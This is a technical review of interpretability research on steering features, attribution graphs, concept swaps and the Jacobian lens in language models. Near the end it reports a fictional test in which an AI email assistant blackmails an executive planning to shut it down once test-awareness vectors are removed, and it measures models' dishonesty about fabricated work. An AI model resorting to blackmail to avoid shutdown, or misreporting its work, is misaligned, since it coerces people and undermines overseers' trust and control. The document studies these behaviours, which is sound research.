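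The most convincing reversal is still Gemma 2 2B's switch to writing as "we", a style it uses in only 6% of its normal replies, but the result comes from 36 replies to three prompts. The labels also came from the researchers' own collection of model replies, and a wider collection of texts might have revealed the "we" style in advance.

Changing several features at once can cause side effects that testing them one at a time would miss. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down three Qwen features together, with labels unrelated to cooking: philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Turning down any one of them to the same strength left a tomato soup recipe intact. With all three down, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content. A detector for such codes flagged 7 of 72 replies, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random pushes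 of about the same size. Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 replies, although they damaged the text in other ways.

### Features whose effect depends on the text

An accurately labeled feature can have different effects on the output in different prompts. For example, if a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt, removing it should lower the score of "apple" when that word is "apple" and the score of "car" when it is "car".

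In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in three dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They call a feature "value-like" if it is associated with fixed information, such as the country a city is in, and "pointer-like" if it is associated with an operation on whatever the prompt contains. For each feature, they took up to 64 texts on which it was active, removed the feature, and recorded how the score of every token in the vocabulary changed. They then compared these changes across texts.

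They found the pointer-like features by choosing those active on at least 90% of the prompts in tasks such as copying a word or applying an invented rule. In one dictionary, removing nine of these features together cut accuracy on a labelling task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. But of the 239 features selected this way, only three pushed the output in one consistent direction, and another three had effects confined to a few directions. Of the rest, 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for.

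Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data had effects in a single consistent direction. Value-like features should have been more consistent than the others, because a fact such as Paris being in France doesn't change with the prompt. Their effects did fall into a few directions more often, in 14 to 36% of features depending on the dictionary.

This test is demanding because it covers every token in the vocabulary. A feature that reliably makes "France" less likely can still fail if the other countries that become more likely differ between prompts. The result is evidence against using a feature to control the whole output predictably, but it doesn't show that the feature's effect on the answer we care about is unreliable.

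### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, interpret features using the model's and autoencoder's weights instead of activating texts. They multiply a feature's encoder vector by the model's token embeddings to see which input tokens should switch the feature on. They multiply its decoder vector by the model's final matrix to see which output tokens it should favour, much like the earlier test for choosing features by their output. A third calculation shows how the decoder vector would affect the attention heads in the next layer.

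Liu and Deng found that about a quarter of features in the two Gemma 2 models they studied favoured a coherent group of output tokens (24% in the smaller model and 26% in the larger). The share depends on thresholds they chose by inspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features in the early layers passed this test, but many were tied to particular input tokens. In the last layer, more than half of the features passed.

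Liu and Deng then removed features that had passed the test and measured the change in the score of the token each feature favoured most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features that had failed. They also found features that mainly steer attention, a role that a label based on texts would not reveal. Removing these features typically disturbed the next layer's attention at least nine times as much as removing comparable ones.

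The output calculation can miss the effects that a mid-layer feature such as "gender bias awareness" has through later layers, a weakness already seen with the Eiffel Tower feature.

### A wrong label or tied concepts

A feature labelled as gender bias might change answers about age for two reasons. The label may be wrong. The feature might represent something like "differences between groups matter here", but have been labelled using mostly texts about gender. Or the label may be right, but the model may connect gender bias with age bias, so that changing one changes the other. In that case, there may be no way to change gender bias alone, even with a better dictionary of features.

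Methods that don't use feature labels, such as prompting, can help check whether a wrong label explains a feature's side effects. Durmus reports such a comparison for abortion and immigration. When a prompt told Sonnet that it generally supports abortion rights, 12.8% of its answers were anti-abortion and 16.3% were anti-immigration. When a prompt told it that it generally opposes abortion, the figures were 83.0% and 51.5%. The share of anti-immigration answers therefore changed half as much as the share of anti-abortion answers. With the pro-life feature, it changed 43% as much.

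The feature's side effect was about as large as that of a plain English instruction. This makes sense if, in the text Sonnet learned from, people who oppose abortion are also more likely to oppose immigration. But the size of the side effect varies, since two prompts with stronger wording moved the abortion answers by 55 points and the immigration answers by only 8.

Training can have similar side effects. Paraschou and colleagues trained three models on only BBQ's gender questions, then tested them on all nine categories. Most categories improved overall. But on questions where the right answer is "not answerable", all three models became significantly worse about physical appearance, and there were also declines for sexual orientation and disability. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten models, including prompts,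 edits to the weights and the removal of a bias direction from the activations. Reducing one kind of bias often made another worse. They attribute this to entangled concepts, but that remains a hypothesis because they measured only the models' preferences between sentences.

The BBQ results could also reflect a general change in how often the models name a person, since doing so more often worsens their performance on the unanswerable questions. If training on gender questions made the models more likely to name someone, they could do worse in other categories even if gender and physical appearance were not linked. The "gender bias awareness" feature could raise the age score in the same way. Counting how often Sonnet chose "not answerable" at each strength would show whether this happened.

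Some side effects seem to depend on which feature is turned. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gave 300 features in each of four models a small push and counted how many features in a later layer changed. In GPT-2 small, features whose directions lie close to many others tended to change more of the later features (a correlation of 0.47). In Llama 3.1 8B, how strongly a feature's direction acts on the output scores was a better predictor (0.46).

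Duan then used such statistics to predict which new features would be clean. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean disturbed other features about a quarter less, relative to their effect on the output, than those predicted to be messy. No single statistic worked best in all four models, and disturbance to other features is only a rough measure of changes in behaviour. Still, if side effects vary this much between features, a messy result with one feature is weak evidence that its concept cannot be edited cleanly.

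The evidence suggests that the pro-life feature had side effects because the model links the concepts involved, since the prompts had a similar effect. The immigration feature barely changed answers about immigration, which suggests that its label is misleading. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation applies to the "gender bias awareness" feature.

### An experiment to separate them

The most informative test would be to train a direction in the same layer to change Sonnet's answers about gender as much as the feature does, with a penalty for any change in its answers about age. Researchers would then try the direction on new questions in a different format. If it worked, the two concepts would be separable at that layer, and the fault would lie with the feature or its label. If attempts to find such a direction kept failing in every layer, while the same method easily separated gender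 from an unrelated subject, the better explanation would be that the two concepts are tied together in the model. Failure would be weaker evidence than success, because the search method might be poor.

Researchers could test the feature's label separately. Without looking at the texts that activate the feature, someone would write a new label from its effects on half of the benchmarks, then use that label to predict its effects on the other half. If the new label were "differences between groups matter here" and it correctly predicted the rise in age bias, the old label would be wrong.

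A third experiment would turn up the gender feature while holding features about age in later layers at their normal strengths. If gender bias still rose and age bias didn't, the side effect on age bias must have passed through those later features. The two concepts would then be linked, but editing several features at once could still change gender bias without changing age bias.

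## Replacing Texas with California in the middle of a model's reasoning

Swapping one concept for another is a stricter test than amplifying a single feature. When a researcher amplifies a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, almost any mention of the bridge counts as a success. But if a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing Texas, replacing Texas with California partway through the computation should make it answer "Sacramento", and only that answer counts as a success.

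### Looking for the steps

Researchers have to find an intermediate step before they can swap it. Templeton and colleagues looked for such steps in Claude 3 Sonnet with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento.

Using their smallest dictionary, they ablated each active feature in the middle layer, one token at a time, and measured how much the score of "Sacramento" fell relative to "Albany", the capital Sonnet was next most likely to name. With about 13 tokens in the prompt and 300 active features on each, this requires about 3,900 runs. Attribution, the estimate they also used for the addition feature, takes much less compute because a single backward pass through the model gives the gradient at every token.

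The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. These are the ideas a person would need to answer the question. But across the prompt, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by activation strength and the California feature 97th. On this prompt and one about a man called John, who wants to be alone and therefore feels sad, ablation effects correlated at about 0.81 with attributions but only 0.12 with activation strength. A list of the most active features is therefore a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.

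To check that these features were not just generally related to Bryant, the researchers asked the model for his team's biggest rival. The Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for rivalries and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as expected if the model uses them only when the question is about the state.

Templeton and colleagues call the Bryant prompt "somewhat cherry-picked". With a baseline other than "Albany", the method could pick out features for trivia questions or for places in general. On some other prompts, it found only features for the wording of the input or for the output. They suspect that in those cases the intermediate steps happen in layers before or after the one they studied. Even on the Bryant prompt, ablation shows only that Sacramento's lead over Albany depended on the California feature,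 not what the model would answer if a feature for another state replaced it.

### A stand-in for the whole model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. They used features from every layer instead of just one. The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025).

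A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from itself. A transcoder instead reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLP will output, so it can take the MLP's place. The version for Haiku is a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features in total. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ at layer 7 = contributions from active features in layers 1, 2, …, 7

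A concept that persists through several layers can then appear once in the analysis, instead of as a new feature in each layer.

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a small 18-layer model with features, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. (They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy ones.) To study a single prompt, they add back the error at each point as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. These changes guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original output, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

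With everything else frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum over earlier features, errors and tokens:

input to feature t = Σ (strength of source s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a Texas feature has strength 6 and a weight of 0.5 into a feature that promotes the word "Austin", so it contributes 3. If a feature for naming capitals contributes 2 and everything else adds up to −1, the total is 4, and the "Austin" feature switches on if its threshold is below 4. In an attribution graph, the features are points and these contributions are arrows. A full graph can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes 90% of the points and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

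Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. It also describes the stand-in model rather than Haiku, so the researchers have to test it by editing Haiku.

### From Austin to Sacramento

The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Another path bypasses Texas, so the two-step route is only part of how the model gets its answer.

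Lindsey and colleagues first inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged, and Haiku gave the capitals of other states. When they inhibited the group for naming a capital, Haiku answered with something other than a capital. The researchers had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

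For the swap, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the matching features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas group and activated the California group. Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also swapped in other places. Those that were not US states needed a stronger intervention, and they suggest this is because the features for these places fit less naturally into the computation the prompt had set up. That is plausible because the prompt refers to "the state", but the same result could occur if the features differ in how strongly they affect the output.

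Other swaps changed a different part of the computation:

| Prompt | What they replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese | Features for opposites, with features for synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the right language |
| The same | Features for small size, with features for heat | The opposite of "hot" in the right language |
| The same | Features for the language of the text | The same answer in the new language |
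| A citation whose year Haiku works out by adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 | The feature for 6 + 9, with one for 9 + 9 | 1998 instead of 1995 |

The citation is a good test because a vague push towards the topic of addition could not produce 1998. The synonym features are also impressive, because they came from an English prompt but worked in French and Chinese too. However, the answer didn't change until the features reached about four times their strength on the English prompt, and the team set them to six times.

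The experiments also test less of the graph than they seem to. When Lindsey and colleagues edit a feature, they hold all layers up to a chosen layer at the edited values. Effects on features before that point automatically agree with the graph. Later effects could differ from it, so the team regards changes in Haiku's answers as the most important evidence.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that its attribution graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. The Dallas result therefore shows that Haiku can work through an intermediate step, but not how often it does.

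### Changing the last word of a line before the line begins

The same method gave a more surprising result for poetry. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. The team had expected the model to choose "rabbit" only at the end of the line.

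To test whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed both at the line break and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed which word was likely to end the line. They then made the same edit at each of the other tokens, one at a time, and it had no effect. This is a strong control because only the position of the edit changed. If the "green" feature simply made the word "green" more likely, adding it near the end of the line should have worked at least as well.

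The edits also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features supported the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the team suppressed those features, the model chose wording that led to "habit". When the team let Haiku rewrite the whole line, it wrote a different sentence that led to the new ending. For example, a poem about moonlight that had continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night" now continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

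Lindsey and colleagues repeated this on 25 randomly chosen poems, adding either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the added word in 70% of cases. The new endings often do not rhyme (for example, "green" with "light"), so the edit can override the rhyme scheme as well as the model's own choice of word. The team lists as a success for "rabbit" one line that ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

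They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed some of the features or Haiku does not always choose the last word in advance. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen have since studied rhyme planning with the same kind of features. According to *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025), Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it represents the word before writing it and that representation affects which word it writes. The experiments on Haiku meet both conditions for the poems where the edit worked.

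### Thousands of swaps in an open model

Birardi and Paulo tried the state swap on a much larger scale. They used Gemma 2 2B and a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. They ran a few short test prompts and grouped each feature by the words on which it was most active, rather than grouping features by hand. They used one city from each of the 50 states, which gave 2,450 ordered pairs of states to swap. They later added three other kinds of two-step question.

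For every swap, the researchers also edited the same number of random features in each layer as in the real edit. They counted an edit as successful if the model's text contained the first token of the new answer.

| Question | Swaps | Success with labelled features | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
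| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Random features are a weak control because most of them have little influence on the answer. The researchers therefore also edited the most influential features in the graph, regardless of their labels, up to the same total influence. This succeeded in only 4.2% of state swaps, so the labels must contain useful information about what the features do.

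The random edits also confirm the advantage of a swap over ablation. In three of the four kinds of question, they suppressed the original answer more than edits to the labelled features did, but didn't lead the model to any particular new answer.

Birardi and Paulo got the 72.8% by trying seven combinations of features for the city, the state and the capital, and keeping the best result for each pair, so it is not the success rate for replacing the state alone. When an edit failed at the default strength, they searched for a better one. Some of the features for the capital directly promote its name, so turning up the features for Sacramento could produce "Sacramento" even if the model never represented a state. Editing all three groups at once was the best choice for only 15% of pairs.

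Some states, including Nevada, Maine and Vermont, were almost impossible to swap in. The researchers think this is because the model often fails to name their capitals even without an edit. A failed swap may therefore mean that the model doesn't know the capital, not that the feature is mislabeled. Most successful swaps used about 2.4 or 6.9 times the features' original strength, well below the default of 20, and higher settings sometimes disrupted the text.

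They could compare their grouping with a human one only for the Dallas graph. When they replaced each of the other 49 states with Texas, the answer changed to Austin in 40 cases with their groups, 38 with the human groups, and none with the random features.

The same steps appear in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes groups of ordinary neurons that match the groups found in Haiku. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Since the experiment didn't put another state in Texas's place, researchers could predict that the model would name a different capital, but not which one. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the grouping and labelling for this model and again recovered the two-step route. Recovering it automatically makes it less likely that researchers are just reading the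 steps into the graphs, although all these experiments use almost the same question.

### The dormant-pathway objection

A swap can produce exactly the predicted answer and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that has one input x, three hidden numbers and one output:

hidden = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

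The output always equals x, which reaches it through the third number. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) leaves out the third number. If we run the network on 1 and on 5, then copy the amount of this direction from the second run into the first, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edited network gives exactly the output it would give for 5, but through a pathway it otherwise never uses.

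In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in the task that Munigety also studied, in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. They used an optimiser to find a direction that carries the order of the two names. They then copied the value along it from a sentence with the names reversed and measured how much of the right name's lead over the wrong one disappeared.

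| What they copied, at the last token after or in layer 8 | Lead removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The best direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, minus the part with no effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying the whole MLP activation slightly increased the right name's lead, so this layer does not normally pass on the order of the names in a way that changes the answer. But copying a single direction within that activation removed almost half of the lead. Removing the part of the direction that does not affect the layer's output eliminated most of this effect, as in the small network.

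### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the results as discoveries about how networks spread information over many neurons. Ordinary inputs usually cause some variation that the next layer ignores, so a direction that includes such variation may still be a good description of what the network represents.

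They also argue that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The edit changed at most 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They would count this as a failure to find anything, and had seen success rates of around 85% in their own work. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to the same answer, so a part matters if editing it removes nearly half the lead, even if that edit alone rarely changes the answer. This seems right for judging whether the layer can affect the output, but 4.2% is far too low for a convincing swap.

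The reply's best-known example is less persuasive. It takes the direction (0, 0, 1) in the small network, which everyone agrees is the right one, and removes the part that doesn't affect the output. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the right direction would also be an illusion. But this result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length 1, as the reply notes that Makelov and colleagues did, the output becomes 5, contrary to the reply's claim that rescaling makes the problem worse. The misleading direction also passes the test after rescaling, so this network is too small for the test to distinguish the two directions.

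The deeper disagreement is about what counts as a pathway. Makelov and colleagues accept that their result can also be described another way, in which the layer contains two signals that normally cancel and the edit changes only one of them. They think this is unlikely in real models, because by their argument almost every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues think such hidden structure would be interesting to find. The two groups could therefore agree on what the edit does and still disagree on whether it has located the concept.

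### Does the objection apply to Texas?

The Texas swap is less exposed to this problem than the search in GPT-2. An optimiser searching for any direction that changes the answer will use a dormant pathway if it finds one. A transcoder is trained to reconstruct MLP outputs on ordinary text, not to change answers. Researchers then choose features partly by their influence on the answer, but they choose from a fixed set. They also edit the MLP's output, after the step that discards most of the dimensions of neuron activity. Makelov and colleagues consider edits to the residual stream less prone to the problem, and in GPT-2 they found a direction there that seems to carry the order of the names.

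The route from California to Sacramento is also unlikely to be dormant, since Haiku's graph for the Oakland prompt has the same route. It is less clear whether the model normally depends on the matching route from Texas to Austin when it answers the Dallas prompt. Strongly activated California features might promote "Sacramento" whatever the model is doing with Texas. Inhibiting the Texas features helps to test this, but it uses a negative strength, which is outside the normal range, and a pathway that is dormant at ordinary strengths can become active there. The same uncertainty applies to swaps made with a newer tool, the Jacobian lens.

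One improvement to the experiment would be to give the California features the same strengths they have on the Oakland prompt and set the Texas features to zero instead of a negative value. The answer might then shift only partly towards Sacramento, because of the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and the size of the shift would show how much of the answer depends on the state. Another would be to keep the original edit but ask for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. Haiku should answer "Los Angeles" if the edit replaces Texas with California, but should get the answer wrong if the edit only promotes the word "Sacramento".

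## Reading and replacing the concepts a model is ready to put into words

Researchers had to train a transcoder, then find, label and group its features, before they could replace the concept of Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead starts with the model's vocabulary and gives each token a direction that tends to make the model output that token, immediately or later.

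In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. The researchers tested whether the J-lens directions have a similar role in Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They take no position on subjective experience.

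### From a Jacobian to a direction for each word

A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one output for a tiny change in one input. Here the inputs are the entries of the residual stream at a middle layer, and the outputs are its entries at the end of the model. Suppose there are only two of each, and the layers in between compute

final₁ = h₁ + 2h₂

final₂ = h₁ × h₂

When h is (3, 1), the Jacobian has the rows (1, 2) and (1, 3). When h is (1, −1), its rows are (1, 2) and (−1, 1). The average has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 2). The effect of h₁ on final₂ cancels out because its sign depends on the text, while the effects on final₁ remain.

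This is the reason for averaging. A Jacobian from one text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that text happens to do with the concept. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, and over every pair of an earlier position t and the same or a later position t′:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

If u is a token's row in the model's last matrix, the token's J-lens vector is

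v = uJ

In the example, a token with u = (1, 1) gets v = (1, 4), whose dot product with the activation (3, 1) is 3 + 4 = 7. The tokens that rank highest by this number are the words that the activation tends to lead to. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they include "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's last matrix directly to the activations of a middle layer. The J-lens adds an estimate of what the layers in between do. The tuned lens trains a map from each layer to the model's final prediction. On a question about the colour of Mars, it gives "red" at layers where the J-lens still gives "Mars". In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, Neel Nanda explains that a trained map learns everything that usually follows from a concept. The Jacobian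 used by the J-lens measures the effect of a change too small to set off those further computations, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

Unlike dictionary features, J-lens vectors come with names and are defined by their effects, but there is only one per token. They also take much less computation to produce. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat both older lenses, and Nanda's team used 25 to reproduce several of the results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Researchers can also use the lens to describe a direction found by another method, as in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), or the weights of a single neuron.

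### The J-space

A model has more tokens than dimensions, so adding enough J-lens vectors can produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the points reachable by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, in positive amounts. Any activation is then the sum of the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

The J-space part is small, never explaining more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. Its contents are meaningful only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that range the lists are mostly noise, and after it they mostly give the next token. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present in the J-space at any comma, counting all the layers in this range.

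### Swapping concepts in reports and in reasoning

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each J-lens vector is present and exchange the amounts. If "spider" is present at 6 and "ant" at 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − 5v_spider + 5v_ant

The strength of the swap comes from the activation itself, which avoids the main worry about clamping the bridge feature at ten times its maximum. But the researchers make the swap at every token and usually in many layers, so the total change can still be unnatural.

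In the first test, the model was asked to think of a sport and name it. It answered "Soccer", and after a swap it answered "Rugby". This is a weak test of the method because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that make words more likely.

Swaps in the middle of a line of reasoning are more informative. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, with a random replacement from the same category, the answer changed as predicted in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often.

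The swap would be weaker evidence if the vector for "spider" already contained some of the vector for "8". Swapping the animals and swapping the answers should then work at the same depth, but in Sonnet 4.5 the animal swap took effect about 17% earlier. Nanda finds this convincing, although on some prompts in Qwen the two kinds of swap were about equally effective.

He was also impressed by an example that required no factual recall. The model had to choose A or B after reading that its last choice had made it happy or sad. At the end of the prompt, before the model began its reply, the J-lens gave words such as "repeat" or "switch". Swapping the directions for these words between the two prompts reversed the choice both ways. There is no obvious reason for the directions to be there that early unless the model uses them to choose.

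Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the same swap works for different questions, which the Texas–California experiment left open. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to those for China. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps gave the predicted answer at normal strength, and 101 did at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps succeeded, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept's J-lens vector was barely present before the swap.

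These results don't show that the J-space is special, because another direction for the same concept might work just as well. To test this, the researchers computed concept vectors without the lens, by subtracting average activations, and split each vector into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance in the naming task and roughly 10 to 15% in the reasoning task.

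| What they swapped | Naming task: new item among the top five answers | Two-step questions: new answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. The larger part of the vector has some effect, but most of that effect disappears when the concept cannot re-enter the J-space in later layers.

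### Injecting a concept and asking about it

A model's answers about its own internal state are hard to check, because a true report and an invented one can read the same. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in October 2025) made such answers checkable by adding the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and then asking the model about its state. In certain scenarios, models detected the injected concept and named it correctly.

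Gurnee and colleagues adapted the experiment by telling Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought in it and starting its reply with a claim to have detected one. With nothing injected, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", which was already high on the J-lens list while the model was reading the instructions. When they added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model named lightning. This worked for most of the concepts they injected. The injected word did not appear earlier in the reply, so the vector was not simply forcing the model to say it.

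When injected at its best strength, the J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as the J-lens vector. The rest of the vector produced few reports even at several times that strength. The researchers also switched off 1% of the attention heads in the useful range of layers, choosing those that best copy J-lens vectors between tokens. This cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

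These figures measure how well the model names a concept, not whether it detects one. The reply always begins with a claim of detection, so the design guarantees a false alarm, such as "elephant", when no concept has been injected. A test of detection would have to let the model answer that no concept is present, and count how often it reports one when none has been injected.

### Tasks that do not depend on the J-space

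In the most useful control, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" inside the model while it read the question. The model answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The results were similar for eight passages.

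The word "Spanish" appeared on the J-lens lists at similar rates in all four tasks. A J-lens reading can therefore correctly identify a concept that the model doesn't use for the task. Probes are hard to interpret for the same reason, since they can detect a concept whether or not the model uses it.

Sometimes information appears in the J-space only when the model is asked for it. When the model continued a text with lines of about equal length, it broke its own lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared on the lists. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

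The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. On ordinary text, the most likely next token usually stayed the same. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. On translation, summarization, trivia questions and sonnet writing, it fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

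Anthropic's *Global workspace*, a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not involve the J-space. This fits the results on multiple-choice questions but not those on trivia questions. The tasks the model could still do after the removal mostly offer the answer as an option or contain it in the text, while the others require the model to produce it. So the removal may partly harm the model's ability to produce new words, as well as its reasoning. Harm to word production cannot easily explain the results on two-step questions, where the answer is a single word and the researchers left in place the words the model was about to say.

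The same vector can also have different effects at different depths. When a sentence implied France, removing the "France" vector between layers 38 and 54 did not stop the model from naming the country. But when the model was asked to name a different country, the removal made it wrongly say France about five times as often. Removing the vector between layers 75 and 92 made the model less likely to say France in both tasks. The model apparently uses the earlier representation to avoid the word and the later one to say it.

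In one fictional test, an AI email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down. Removing vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced the share of replies that called the situation a test from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Nanda points out that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing that it was in a test, and what it writes affects what it does next. The result is therefore weaker evidence about what the model recognizes without saying so than the swaps that change a single answer.

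In the other experiment, Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections when someone interrupted a task, then tested it without interruptions. Its dishonesty score when reporting on fabricated work fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. The removal therefore undid most of the improvement without making the model more dishonest in general. On a second test, it reversed only part of the improvement and also made the untrained model worse.

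### Noisy averages and the J++ lens

The J-lens gives every token position equal weight in its average, so positions with very noisy gradients corrupt the result. In October 2026, Anthropic published a preliminary account of a correction by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey, called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations at each layer, computes a Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so the J++ lens can directly replace the J-lens. It also found intermediate steps more reliably.

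The J++ lens also includes an earlier correction. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how gradients pass back through the model, treating some quantities as constants so that errors build up less. On the token "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5 (the layer number, not a percentage), while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. Early layers had therefore seemed emptier than they were, partly because of a fault in the J-lens. On nearly all the models tested, removing R-lens directions for an intermediate step also lowered accuracy more than removing J-lens directions, so the correction improved the directions as well as the word lists.

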